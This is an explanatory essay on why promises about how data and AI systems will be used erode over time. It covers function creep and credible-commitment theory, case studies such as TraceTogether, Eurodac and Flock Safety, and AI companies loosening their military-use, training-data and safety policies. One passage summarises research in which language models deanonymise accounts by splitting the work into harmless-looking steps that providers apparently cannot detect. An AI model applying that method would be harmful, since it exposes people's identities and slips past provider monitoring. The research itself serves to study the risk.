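# Making commitments about how AI systems and their data will be used hold over time

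## What a promise about use is, and why it can fail later

A use commitment is a promise by a government or a company that data or an AI system will be used only for certain purposes, or never for certain others. Governments make such promises when they ask people to hand over information, as Singapore's did when it said that data from its Covid-19 app TraceTogether would be used only for contact tracing. AI companies make them in privacy policies, contracts and the rules they set for customers. Most problems with these commitments arise because the body that makes the promise, the promisor, usually keeps the data or the system and can still use it for something else.

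The wording of a promise determines how it treats uses that nobody thought of when it was made. An "only for" promise rules them all out, while a "never for" promise allows any that its list doesn't cover.

### Purpose limitation and function creep

European data protection law turns the "only for" promise into a legal duty called purpose limitation, set out in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) splits the rule into two components. Purpose specification requires whoever collects personal data to do so for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and to define them at the outset. Compatible use bars the holder from processing the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The rule has always allowed a new purpose that is close enough to the old one, so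 its strength depends heavily on how "compatible" is interpreted. It also allows a more distant purpose that has its own legal basis, such as the person's consent or the needs of scientific research.

The rule is meant to prevent what is usually called function creep. Hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had analysed it before the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

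In that definition, a system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than everything it can do. For example, a company might use a system to control which workers may enter its grounds. Adding a second gate extends that activity, but if managers start reading the entry times as an attendance record, the system is doing a different kind of thing, and the change is transformative. The change is imperceptible when it passes for a small extension of the earlier use, even if nobody keeps it secret. Koops locates the problem in a change that people have not sufficiently acknowledged as transformative. The word "therewith" signals that "contestable" follows from the other two terms. Because a change of kind has happened without the discussion it calls for, people have grounds to demand one, though they may still decide afterward that the new use is fine.

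This is also how Koops tells function creep from innovation. If a government announces a new use, debates it and passes a law to allow it, the result is hardly function creep in his sense, because everyone could recognise the change. It may still break a use commitment, because people handed over their data under the old promise, before the debate.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, argues that the idea of function creep rests on a mistaken premise. Developers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems to be repurposed, he writes, and the possibility of adding functions is one of the systems' core features. In his view, calling this "creep" treats a routine event as an anomaly and suggests that someone previously had the system under control. He calls function creep the "modus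 operandi" of algorithmic systems. He also doubts proposals to design limits into the systems, because he thinks the belief that design can control use is part of what lets creep happen.

His main case is the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, which registers aid recipients in a biometric database. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to recipients' data. The system's functions had not changed, but the mere possibility of such a use was enough to put people in danger.

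The objection seems right about how often systems change, and later cases support it. It does less damage to Koops's definition, which depends on whether anyone acknowledged the change and doesn't assume that such changes are rare. But it does undermine the assumption that a stated purpose will hold unless something goes wrong. If systems are normally repurposed, a commitment about use is an attempt to prevent what would usually happen, and it needs something to keep it in force. The Syrian case also suggests that even a true promise may protect people rather poorly if nobody can verify it.

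### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades under the name of credible commitment. A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it, because the one who made it would lose by breaking it or cannot break it. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves one side with an incentive to cheat, and that a convincing promise is often hard to make. His example is the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation. Nobody wants to be sued, but Schelling calls this right "the power to accept a commitment", because no one will lend to a company that cannot be sued.

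A promisor can also pledge its reputation, but Schelling noted that this works only if both the promise and the outcome are public. Some outcomes are hard to observe. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot tell how the seller voted. Commitments about use often have the same problem, since a person whose record is in a database cannot see who queries it. Schelling also mentions a drastic solution. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness, and the equivalent for data is to delete it.

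The same reasoning applies to statements of principle by AI developers. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that an explicit commitment to behave ethically cannot by itself signal ethical intent. It does so only where such commitments reliably go together with ethical behaviour, and a company can make one without changing much of what it does.

A promisor can be sincere and still have reason to break the promise later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a promise can be the best one to make today but no longer the best one to keep once others have relied on it. This is called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants no houses on a flood plain and says it will build no levees there. People know that once houses are there, it will make sense for the government to protect them, so they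 build, and the government then builds the levees. Their other example, patents, is closer to the case of data. The prospect of a patent encourages investment in invention, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

The mathematics is short. Let $x_1$ be what people do first, $\pi_2$ the policy chosen later, $x_2$ people's response to it, and $S$ the welfare of society; the functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how people's decisions depend on policy. The best plan, chosen in advance, satisfies

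$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

The first two terms measure how the later policy affects welfare, given how people have already acted. The last term measures how the expectation of that policy affected their first decision. A policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period drops the last term because $x_1$ has already happened. If $x_1$ is the decision to hand over data, the dropped term is the effect that trust in the promise had on that decision.

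The problem can arise even when a government is neither shortsighted nor greedy. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the entire future and still goes wrong, because nothing makes later officials count the effect of their choices on decisions people made earlier. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found the surprising part of the result to be that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no one's interests conflict.

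Needing data again next year may not be enough to make a government or company keep its promises about use, even if breaking them would damage its reputation. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) describes how concern for reputation failed to hold the English Crown to its loan terms. The Stuart kings broke their terms even though they needed to borrow repeatedly; the Crown took a forced loan of just under £100,000 in 1617 and did not repay it until 1628. North and Weingast argued that reputation fails under strain because a ruler whose survival is at stake discounts the future heavily. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented the people with the wealth. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast concluded more generally that the same rule has different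 effects depending on whether the sovereign can readily revise it. In their view, institutions supplement reputation where it fails rather than replacing it.

### A condition for comparing cases

One inequality puts these ideas side by side. It is a device for comparing cases, not a finding, and none of the authors above proposed it. A promise holds while

$$V < p \times L + K$$

Here $V$ is the promisor's gain from the new use, $p$ is the chance that someone notices the change and acts on it, $L$ is the promisor's resulting loss, and $K$ is the effort needed to make the change, whether in votes, negotiations or engineering.

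If $V = 8$, $p = 0.3$, $L = 20$ and $K = 1$, in arbitrary units, the right-hand side is 7 and the promise narrowly fails. If an auditor or a newspaper then raises $p$ to 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 11 and the promise holds. If better analysis later raises $V$ to 14, the promise fails again, even though nobody has weakened any safeguards. Restoring it would require raising $p$ above 0.65 or $K$ above 4.

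The older arguments fit fairly well here. Schelling's publicity affects $p$, and the right to be sued affects $L$. A Parliament that must agree raises $K$. A war makes $L$ seem smaller to a ruler who may not be around to suffer it, and it also tends to raise $V$, which is why promises are so hard to keep in emergencies. Deleting the data reduces $V$ to zero.

No one can measure the quantities in the inequality precisely, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the official who collects the gain may leave the loss to a successor. It also doesn't determine whether a promise ought to hold, since a large $V$ could come from a profitable advertising business or from solving a murder.

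### What AI changes

Promisors usually set limits on data when it is collected, based on the analysis possible at that time. Analysis then improves while the records sit in storage, so $V$ can rise for years without any new collection. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this argument in February 2026 in its dispute with the US Department of War over limits on military use of its models. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and the company argued that powerful AI can assemble such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, automatically and at massive scale. In a court brief, two American civil liberties groups raised a similar concern about the breadth of the data that the department and other agencies hold (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

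Those sources are parties and advocates in a dispute, but experimental work supports a similar conclusion. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed that large language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real identities at scale. They did this better than earlier methods, and in many cases where those methods could not work because there was no structured data. The pipeline needed only publicly available models and standard interfaces. A collection of posts that was nearly worthless for identifying anyone when a company stored it can therefore become useful for that purpose later. The study also bears on $p$, because it splits the attack into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own, and the researchers doubt that model providers could detect it.

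Stored data has also become training material. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, observe that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty-programme records to train models, but often seek to reuse them for predictive analysis. The resulting model can then reach organisations that never received the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from patients' recorded voices, with their consent and to improve treatment. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on people who call its hotline. They argue that European data protection law does not prevent the transfer if the model contains only anonymous data, although it does cover the insurer's use of the model on a particular applicant. They propose extending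 purpose limitation to the model itself, so that no one may train, use or transfer it except for the purposes for which the data was originally collected.

That would work for the hospital, which had a purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. *AI Model Registries* (2024) notes that official registers of medical devices, pesticides and chemicals ask developers for the intended use of each product, and that the question has no easy answer for a model like GPT-4, which its developer trained to predict the next word and which people use to generate long texts. The training data doesn't supply a purpose either, since the people who wrote it had countless different ones. With no original purpose to return to, Koops's "proper activity" is in practice defined by the developer's own list of forbidden uses. Such a list is a promise of the "never for" kind, so it permits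 every use it doesn't name. The developer can also usually rewrite it, so $K$ may be little more than the effort of editing a web page.

There are six competing views on what could make such a promise last. The first is that it should stay revisable, with every change made in public. The second is that a contract can hold even a government customer to it. The third is that a government must remain free to use AI systems and their data in any lawful way. The fourth is that only legislation can make the promise binding. The fifth is that engineers should build systems so that outsiders can check the promise or no one can break it. The sixth is that someone other than the promisor should control changes to it.

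## How limits on public data gave way: four cases

The best-documented failures of commitments about how data will be used come from public data systems, because ministers have to answer questions in parliament and anyone can look up an old version of a law. The commitments in the four cases below failed in different ways. One was already untrue when a minister made it, while another stood in law for more than a decade before the legislature rewrote it.

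### TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users' phones had been nearby, and it kept that record, encrypted, on the owner's phone for 25 days. The health ministry received the record only if the owner tested positive. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament on 5 June that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). That month he also called the app and its data "purely for contact tracing, period", according to WFAE's *Singapore Says COVID-19 Contact Tracing Data Can Be Requested By Police* (2021).

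The promise was already untrue, because Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. The police used this power to get TraceTogether data once, after a murder in May 2020, but found nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the junior home affairs minister, Desmond Tan (2021), gave the month of the murder but not the date of the request. Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reports that the request was also made in May. If that is right, the police had already asked for the data when Balakrishnan told Parliament it had only one use.

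Near the end of October, a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was sure that the police couldn't use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that the police could, and that they had already asked for it once. By his later account, reported by Mothership (2021), he then had "sleepless nights" and several rounds of discussion with cabinet colleagues about whether to exempt the data. In early December a member of parliament filed a question on the same point. Tan (2021) answered it on 4 January 2021 in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, saying that the police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether's. Until then, the programme had promised in its privacy statement to use the data only for contact tracing, as Reuters' *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police*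 (2021) pointed out. The programme rewrote the statement the same day to mention the police power.

So the government knew for about two months before it told the public. In November, while ministers were still discussing an exemption, 68% of Singaporeans surveyed were highly confident that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, according to CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. Just under a third of residents had the app in early June, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether Tokens*. By January, 78% were taking part, and all of them had joined under a false description of the system. The government had made high take-up a condition for relaxing Covid restrictions, and migrant workers had been required to join since May.

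In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021), the minister, explained to Parliament on 5 January 2021 that he hadn't thought of the Criminal Procedure Code, and nothing in the public record contradicts him. A month later, according to Mothership's (2021) timeline, he remarked that things would have been different if he had added the words "subject to prevailing legislation" the previous June. He was probably right about the row, but those words would have made the promise meaningless, because a commitment to use data only as current law allows adds nothing to the law and changes whenever the law does.

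Three days after that session, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation. Parliament passed it on 2 February under an urgent procedure. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) restricts public agencies to contact tracing and lets the police obtain the data only for seven categories of serious offence, which include murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. Several of its provisions deal directly with what had gone wrong:

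- The limits apply "despite any other written law", so section 20 no longer overrides them.
- They cover data collected before the law as well as after it.
- A person may refuse an order for data that breaches them.
- An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The maximum fine under the general rules for public officers was S$5,000.
- Ministers cannot lengthen the list of offences by order. Only Parliament can.

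The bill left the police with much less power to use the data than they had held all along, but more than the minister had promised. According to *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (Siew, 2021), the opposition Workers' Party would have preferred no police use at all but voted for the bill as an improvement, while the Progress Singapore Party opposed it. An opposition member raised the example of Australia, which had barred ordinary police use of its app's data by law. Tan replied that every country is different.

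As Parliament debated the limit, some members instead asked the government to add further crimes, such as offences against children and vulnerable people. Tan conceded that the data would help solve such crimes but refused, saying they were less serious than those in the seven categories. The exchange illustrates how hard it is to defend a limit one case at a time. Balakrishnan himself asked who would refuse the parents of a kidnapped child if they begged the police to unlock the child's token, the small device that Singapore gave to people who didn't use the phone app.

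The episode seems to have done the government little harm. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked it to delete their data, and 390,000 joined TraceTogether. These figures are weaker evidence of trust than they appear, because the authorities were making the program a condition of entry to workplaces and schools. The leader of the opposition described people who switched the app on to get through a door and off once inside.

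### Eurodac

Eurodac is the European Union's database of fingerprints from asylum seekers and from people caught crossing its borders irregularly. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) created the database to help apply the Dublin Convention, the agreement on which member state must handle an asylum claim. If a person applies in Germany and their fingerprints match a record from Greece, Germany can ask Greece to take over the case. The regulation itself limited how the data could be used, allowing processing in Eurodac "only for the purposes" set out in one article of the convention, according to the text reproduced by EU Monitor. The system began operating in January 2003.

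By November 2005 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, was describing internal security authorities' lack of access to Eurodac as a shortcoming. It proposed police access in 2009, and its draft acknowledged that this would change Eurodac's original purpose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2010), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, seriously doubted that the proposal was legitimate. Member states had recently agreed to search one another's police fingerprint databases but had not finished setting this up, so nobody could yet know whether the police needed Eurodac as well. The people in the database were also not suspects, and many had fled persecution.

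The Commission tried again in May 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor explained in *EURODAC* (2012) that the plan was unequal because the police could use a fingerprint from a crime scene to identify an asylum seeker but not most other people, for whom no similar database existed. Its head, Peter Hustinx, objected to allowing a new and harmful use "just because the data has already been collected". The watchdog also said the Commission had still not shown that existing tools were insufficient.

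The European Union adopted police access anyway. *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), which replaced the original law in July 2015, let national police and the EU police agency Europol compare fingerprints with those in Eurodac to investigate terrorism and other serious crime. The new law kept the old limiting sentence almost word for word. Data could still be processed "only for the purposes set out in this Regulation", but those purposes now included police work, which shows that an "only for" promise gives no protection against someone who can add purposes.

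The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) went much further. Vavoula (2024), in *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database*, counts no fewer than ten purposes in its first article, among them returning irregular migrants, resettling refugees, protecting children and producing statistics. She also sets out how the rules for collecting and sharing data changed:

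| | 2013 regulation | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for fingerprinting | 14 | 6 |
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and a facial image |
| People found staying irregularly | Optional check, nothing stored | Mandatory storage |
| Retention for irregular border crossers | 18 months | Five years |
| Police access to recognised refugees' data | Three years, then blocked | Until erasure |
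| Intelligence services | Excluded | Eligible for access |
| Transfers outside the EU | Law enforcement only | Also to arrange returns |

The system was already large before any of this applied, with member states sending it nearly 1.8 million sets of fingerprints in 2023. *EU's landmark asylum reform takes effect* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the wider asylum reform, which includes the regulation, took effect on 12 June 2026.

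The new purposes can also apply to fingerprints stored before the change. Vavoula warns that people may face a return procedure because of fingerprints they gave under the old rules, without anyone having told them of the new use. This is an unusually harsh case of time inconsistency, because most of these people had no real choice about giving their fingerprints, since refusal can lead to detention.

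It is debatable whether Eurodac counts as function creep in Koops's sense. The 2013 change of purpose was hardly imperceptible, since the Commission had announced it in writing and a watchdog had objected twice. The second expansion was more obscure because, as Vavoula notes, legislators kept an interim agreement on the text secret for years and worked through piecemeal amendments that were hard to follow. Still, both changes took a lot of effort (the $K$ of the previous section's inequality). Police access took about eight years from the first official complaint to the law, and the next expansion took another eight from the Commission's 2016 proposal. The procedure delayed the changes but did not prevent them, probably because legislators had so little to lose. Asylum seekers cannot vote in EU elections or take back their fingerprints.

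### DAMD

The Danish General Practice Database (DAMD in Danish) began as a tool for family doctors. Software in their practices copied information from patients' records and returned reports on how well each practice was treating chronic illnesses such as diabetes. Jon Aaen, Jeppe Agger Nielsen and Andrea Carugati traced the database's history over 15 years in *The dark side of data ecosystems* and found that it had grown in three ways. Its purposes spread from improving care in a practice to research and health administration (function creep), more organisations gained a stake in the data (stakeholder creep), and it collected far more information about patients than its original purpose required (data creep).

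The distinction is useful because these kinds of growth can lead to one another. A research group that joins a diabetes database will want other diagnoses too, and the fuller records then attract the next user. Each request may look reasonable compared with the one before it. A check on purposes alone could miss much of this, since collecting another diagnosis for "quality improvement" doesn't change the stated purpose.

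Participation was voluntary at first, but it later became part of the doctors' collective agreement with the regions that run Danish health care. In 2014 doctors and journalists began to ask what legal basis the database had. The health authorities concluded that much of the data collection had none, and the collection stopped that autumn. After the scandal broke, the Danish National Archives wanted to preserve the records for history, which would have added yet another purpose. The dispute ended in 2015 when the data was deleted.

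Doctors therefore lost the reports on chronic illness along with everything else. In Singapore a broken promise led to a few hundred deletion requests, while in Denmark it ended a system that people had found useful for years. The outcomes may have differed partly because Danish family doctors, who produced the data and had a professional duty of confidentiality, could complain as a group.

### Flock Safety

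Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies cameras to American police departments, towns and private customers. The cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their licence plates, and the police can search for where a car has been. Towns typically accepted the cameras as a way to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. The company assured them that each customer owned its data and decided who could search it.

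That assurance was weaker than it sounded, because a police department could share its cameras with a national network, and officers in thousands of other departments could then search them by typing in a reason. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that search logs from the police department of Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches that local officers around the country had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. The federal immigration agency, ICE, had no contract with Flock, but it didn't need one if a local officer would search on its behalf. Illinois had passed a law against using such data for immigration enforcement.

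In August 2025 the Illinois Secretary of State announced that an audit had found that US Customs and Border Protection had access to the state's data. Flock acknowledged running limited pilot projects with federal agencies and paused them. Austin, Texas, had already let its Flock programme lapse that summer, and Evanston, Illinois, then moved to end its contract. Other cities followed, including Santa Cruz, California, in January 2026.

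Flock's product also changed. Flock had sold microphones to detect gunshots, and in 2025 it advertised that they could also pick up human voices in distress. It added a way for police to search camera images by written description, without a plate number. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, that would have let police ask Ring's customers for footage. After a public backlash, the two companies cancelled the partnership in February 2026, before it started.

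Flock's customers had an advantage that most people in the other cases lacked, because the system recorded each search with the officer's stated reason and American public-records laws let outsiders ask for the logs. This raised the chance that someone would notice ($p$). A city council could also respond by cancelling, so the company faced a real loss ($L$). Neither the logs nor the threat of cancellation helped much with searches that had already happened, and an officer who typed a vague reason such as "investigation" could leave little trace of the search's purpose. Residents of a town that cancelled would still pass the cameras of the next town.

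### How purposes widen

Across these cases, purposes widened by four routes, and each calls for a different safeguard.

**An older law overrides the promise.** In Singapore, the power to take the data existed before the app did, so nobody had to change anything and $K$ was zero from the start. Only the police's restraint kept the promise from failing more often. People making a promise like this can guard against the problem by first checking which existing powers apply to the data, and then disclosing them. Once someone asked, Balakrishnan's staff quickly found that such a power existed.

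**The legislature widens the purpose.** This happened with Eurodac. It is the slowest and most public of the four routes, and the hardest to challenge afterwards because the new use is lawful. The people who gave the data may be too few or too powerless to affect the vote.

**New users join.** DAMD and Flock could each gain users through an agreement, a sharing setting or a favor to another agency, without needing a single decisive vote. $K$ is small each time, and the gain from the data ($V$) grows as more organisations find a use for it. A new user can also change what the data is used for without any change to the system, as happened when local police searched license plates on behalf of immigration officers.

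**The technology gains functions.** Flock could add a way of searching to cameras that a town had approved years earlier. Eurodac's facial images are a partial example, since they make a new kind of matching possible, but legislators had to approve that change. A software supplier can usually act faster than the public bodies that oversee it, and a town may never have voted on the functions added to its cameras after it approved them.

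In *Function Creep, Altered Affordances, and Safeguard Rollbacks*, the Swedish legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi draws on Swedish surveillance law to argue that function creep is only part of what goes wrong with surveillance laws. He distinguishes it from two other changes. Altered affordances are new things that a technology makes possible under an old power, much like the last of the four routes. In a safeguard rollback, a legislature removes the protections that helped justify a power when it was introduced, and the purpose can stay the same.

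The limits on police use of Eurodac were loosened while the stated purpose stayed the same. Both the 2013 and 2024 regulations let the police use it against terrorism and serious crime. Under the 2013 regulation, they first had to search national databases and those of other member states, and they lost access to a recognised refugee's fingerprints after three years. The 2024 regulation weakened the first condition and dropped the second. Checking only whether the police kept to the stated purpose would not reveal either change.

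TraceTogether had a similar weakness. Tan told Parliament that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, that the Criminal Investigation Department would approve every request, and that the system would log access. None of these conditions is in the statute, so the police could have relaxed them without asking Parliament and without any change to the list of seven categories.

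### Limits that held

Researchers and journalists chose these cases because something had gone wrong. They rarely write case studies of databases that are used only for their original purpose for 20 years. The cases therefore cannot show how often use commitments fail, and they are better evidence of how limits fail than of how likely any particular limit is to fail.

Some evidence points the other way, and the best of it comes from Singapore after the 2021 law. In April 2022 the home affairs minister said that the police had not used the data in any investigation since that single request, even for the serious offences for which the law allowed it (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, 2022). The law also contained a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power or requires deletion on a set date or event, in this case a minister's decision that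 the country no longer needed the system. The minister set the date at 5 January 2024, and the government had deleted the contact-tracing data by 1 February, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

Even the limit that held best gave way slightly, in one exception for data from the May 2020 murder case. The police are keeping that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence years later, though Tan had described it as useless to the investigation. The reason is sensible, but Balakrishnan had told Parliament in February 2021 that data used in criminal investigations would be deleted once the court proceedings were over. The statute didn't prevent the exception, because its deletion duty covers the tracing system and records used for contact tracing, not police evidence.

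The law probably deserves some of the credit for the rest, since it removed the older power and threatened officials with prison. Officials also had little temptation to break the limit, because phones and tokens erased their records after 25 days, a suspect could leave both at home, and the data lost most of its value when the pandemic ended. It is hard to know whether the limit would have stopped a determined official. The figures on police use come from the government itself, and the law assigned investigations of misuse to public officers appointed by the responsible minister. During the debate, one member of the ruling party asked for a published report on how agencies had used the data, and Siew called for an independent ombudsman, but the law provided for neither.

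## How AI companies changed their own rules on use and data

An AI company can change its own rules without the kind of parliamentary vote that Singapore's government needed after 2021 to give the police wider access to TraceTogether data. The company writes, interprets and enforces its privacy terms, most of its safety promises, and its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic each loosened rules of this kind. Some told everyone affected, while one said only that it had made its policy easier to read.

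### Military use and surveillance

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then replaced this with a shorter rule against harming oneself or others, which kept developing or using weapons as an example but dropped the ban on military use. A note at the top of OpenAI's *Usage policies* described the new text as "more readable", and the changelog entry for that day mentions only clarity and extra guidance for particular services. The Intercept noticed the deletion and made it public within the week in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

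The new rule covered much less, since a ban on weapons, unlike a ban on military use, allows work such as an army's payroll software. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work wasn't weapons development, narrowly defined. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

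Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she writes that the company completely prohibited military use when she joined in 2021, and that the language that replaced this ban in 2024 gave few specifics. She thinks AI companies keep such policies vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. Her example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models. In February 2026 a spokesperson said that this use would have to comply with the usage policy, but compliance depended on whether a tool that turns speech into digital commands counts as part of a weapon. Such vagueness makes it less likely that anyone will act on a breach (a lower $p$), because people can know exactly what a customer is doing and still disagree about whether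 the rule allows it.

Meta kept its rule but made exceptions to it. The licence for Llama, its family of downloadable models, came with a policy that barred military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 the company announced that US agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that removed their military restrictions that year. That is closer to the practical effect than to the wording of Meta's policy, which still barred everyone else from these uses and did not mention the exceptions.

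Google's pledge was the most specific of the three, and it came out of a staff revolt. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google withdrew from it. Google then published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", with four entries:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
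- weapons, and anything else meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Even then the company said it would go on working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles, dropping the list of things it would never do in favor of making its own judgment case by case. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, keeps softer versions of the first and last entries, promising to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. It has no equivalent of the entries on weapons and surveillance. Instead, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, Google promises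 "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

The post explains at some length why Google wanted new principles, but it doesn't mention that the old ones listed forbidden uses. Bicheno (2025) wrote in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* that Google didn't highlight the removal, "but plenty of media spotted it anyway".

### User content and conversations

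The changes to data terms in 2025 directly affected far more people. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms, followed them through the year. In *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Naidu (2026) found that large technology companies were collecting more data for AI, including people's conversations with AI tools, and that the terms depended heavily on where a person lived.

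LinkedIn was already training its models on members' data in the United States and most of the world. In 2025 it extended this to the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, using profile data and public posts. Members there were included unless they opted out. LinkedIn also said it would share data with other Microsoft businesses to target advertising. The Danish doctors' database gained new users in a similar way.

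From December 2025, Meta used people's interactions with its AI tools to choose the ads and posts they saw on Facebook and Instagram. The change excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Users in the United States and elsewhere could not opt out, and 36 civil society organisations asked the US consumer-protection regulator to suspend the change. Google announced in November that its research assistant, Gemini Deep Research, could draw on a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat, and this applied in every country at once. The new function uses data Google already held, and Naidu doesn't report that Google trained models on that data.

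Naidu attributes the differences between countries to regulation and how severely regulators enforce it. Meta's exclusions fit that explanation well. LinkedIn's case is less encouraging because the company still trained on European members' data, though it started later and gave them a setting they could switch off.

Anthropic's change stood out because the company had distinguished itself from competitors by not training on its users' chats, as heise online's *Opt-out required* noted. Under the old terms, it trained on chats only if users opted in, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. From August 2025, it could do so unless they opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes this as "giving users the choice". Users had a choice under both sets of terms, but under the new ones Anthropic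 could train on the chats of anyone who clicked through without reading.

The announcement is otherwise fairly specific. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep the conversations of those who agreed for five years, instead of the 30 days that applied to everyone else. It would not train on deleted conversations. Wheeler notes that when people opted out, the company could still process conversations that it had flagged for safety review or that users had sent as feedback.

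The stricter promise still covered customers on commercial terms, such as businesses, government agencies and software developers, probably because they read contracts and can take a lot of money elsewhere. In the earlier inequality, a company's loss ($L$) would be large if it broke a promise to them, but almost zero if it broke one to a single person with a free account.

### Anthropic's safety policy

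The fullest public record of a company revising a commitment is about what Anthropic would build and release. That isn't strictly a commitment about use, but Anthropic faced the same problem of binding itself in advance.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and matches them with safeguards. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the company would need strong protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Read plainly, this means Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

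On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that with a looser policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It separates the measures the company will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Protection against theft by the best-resourced states, for instance, moved from a future requirement to a recommendation. The company also set itself safety targets, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and promised to grade its progress on them openly.

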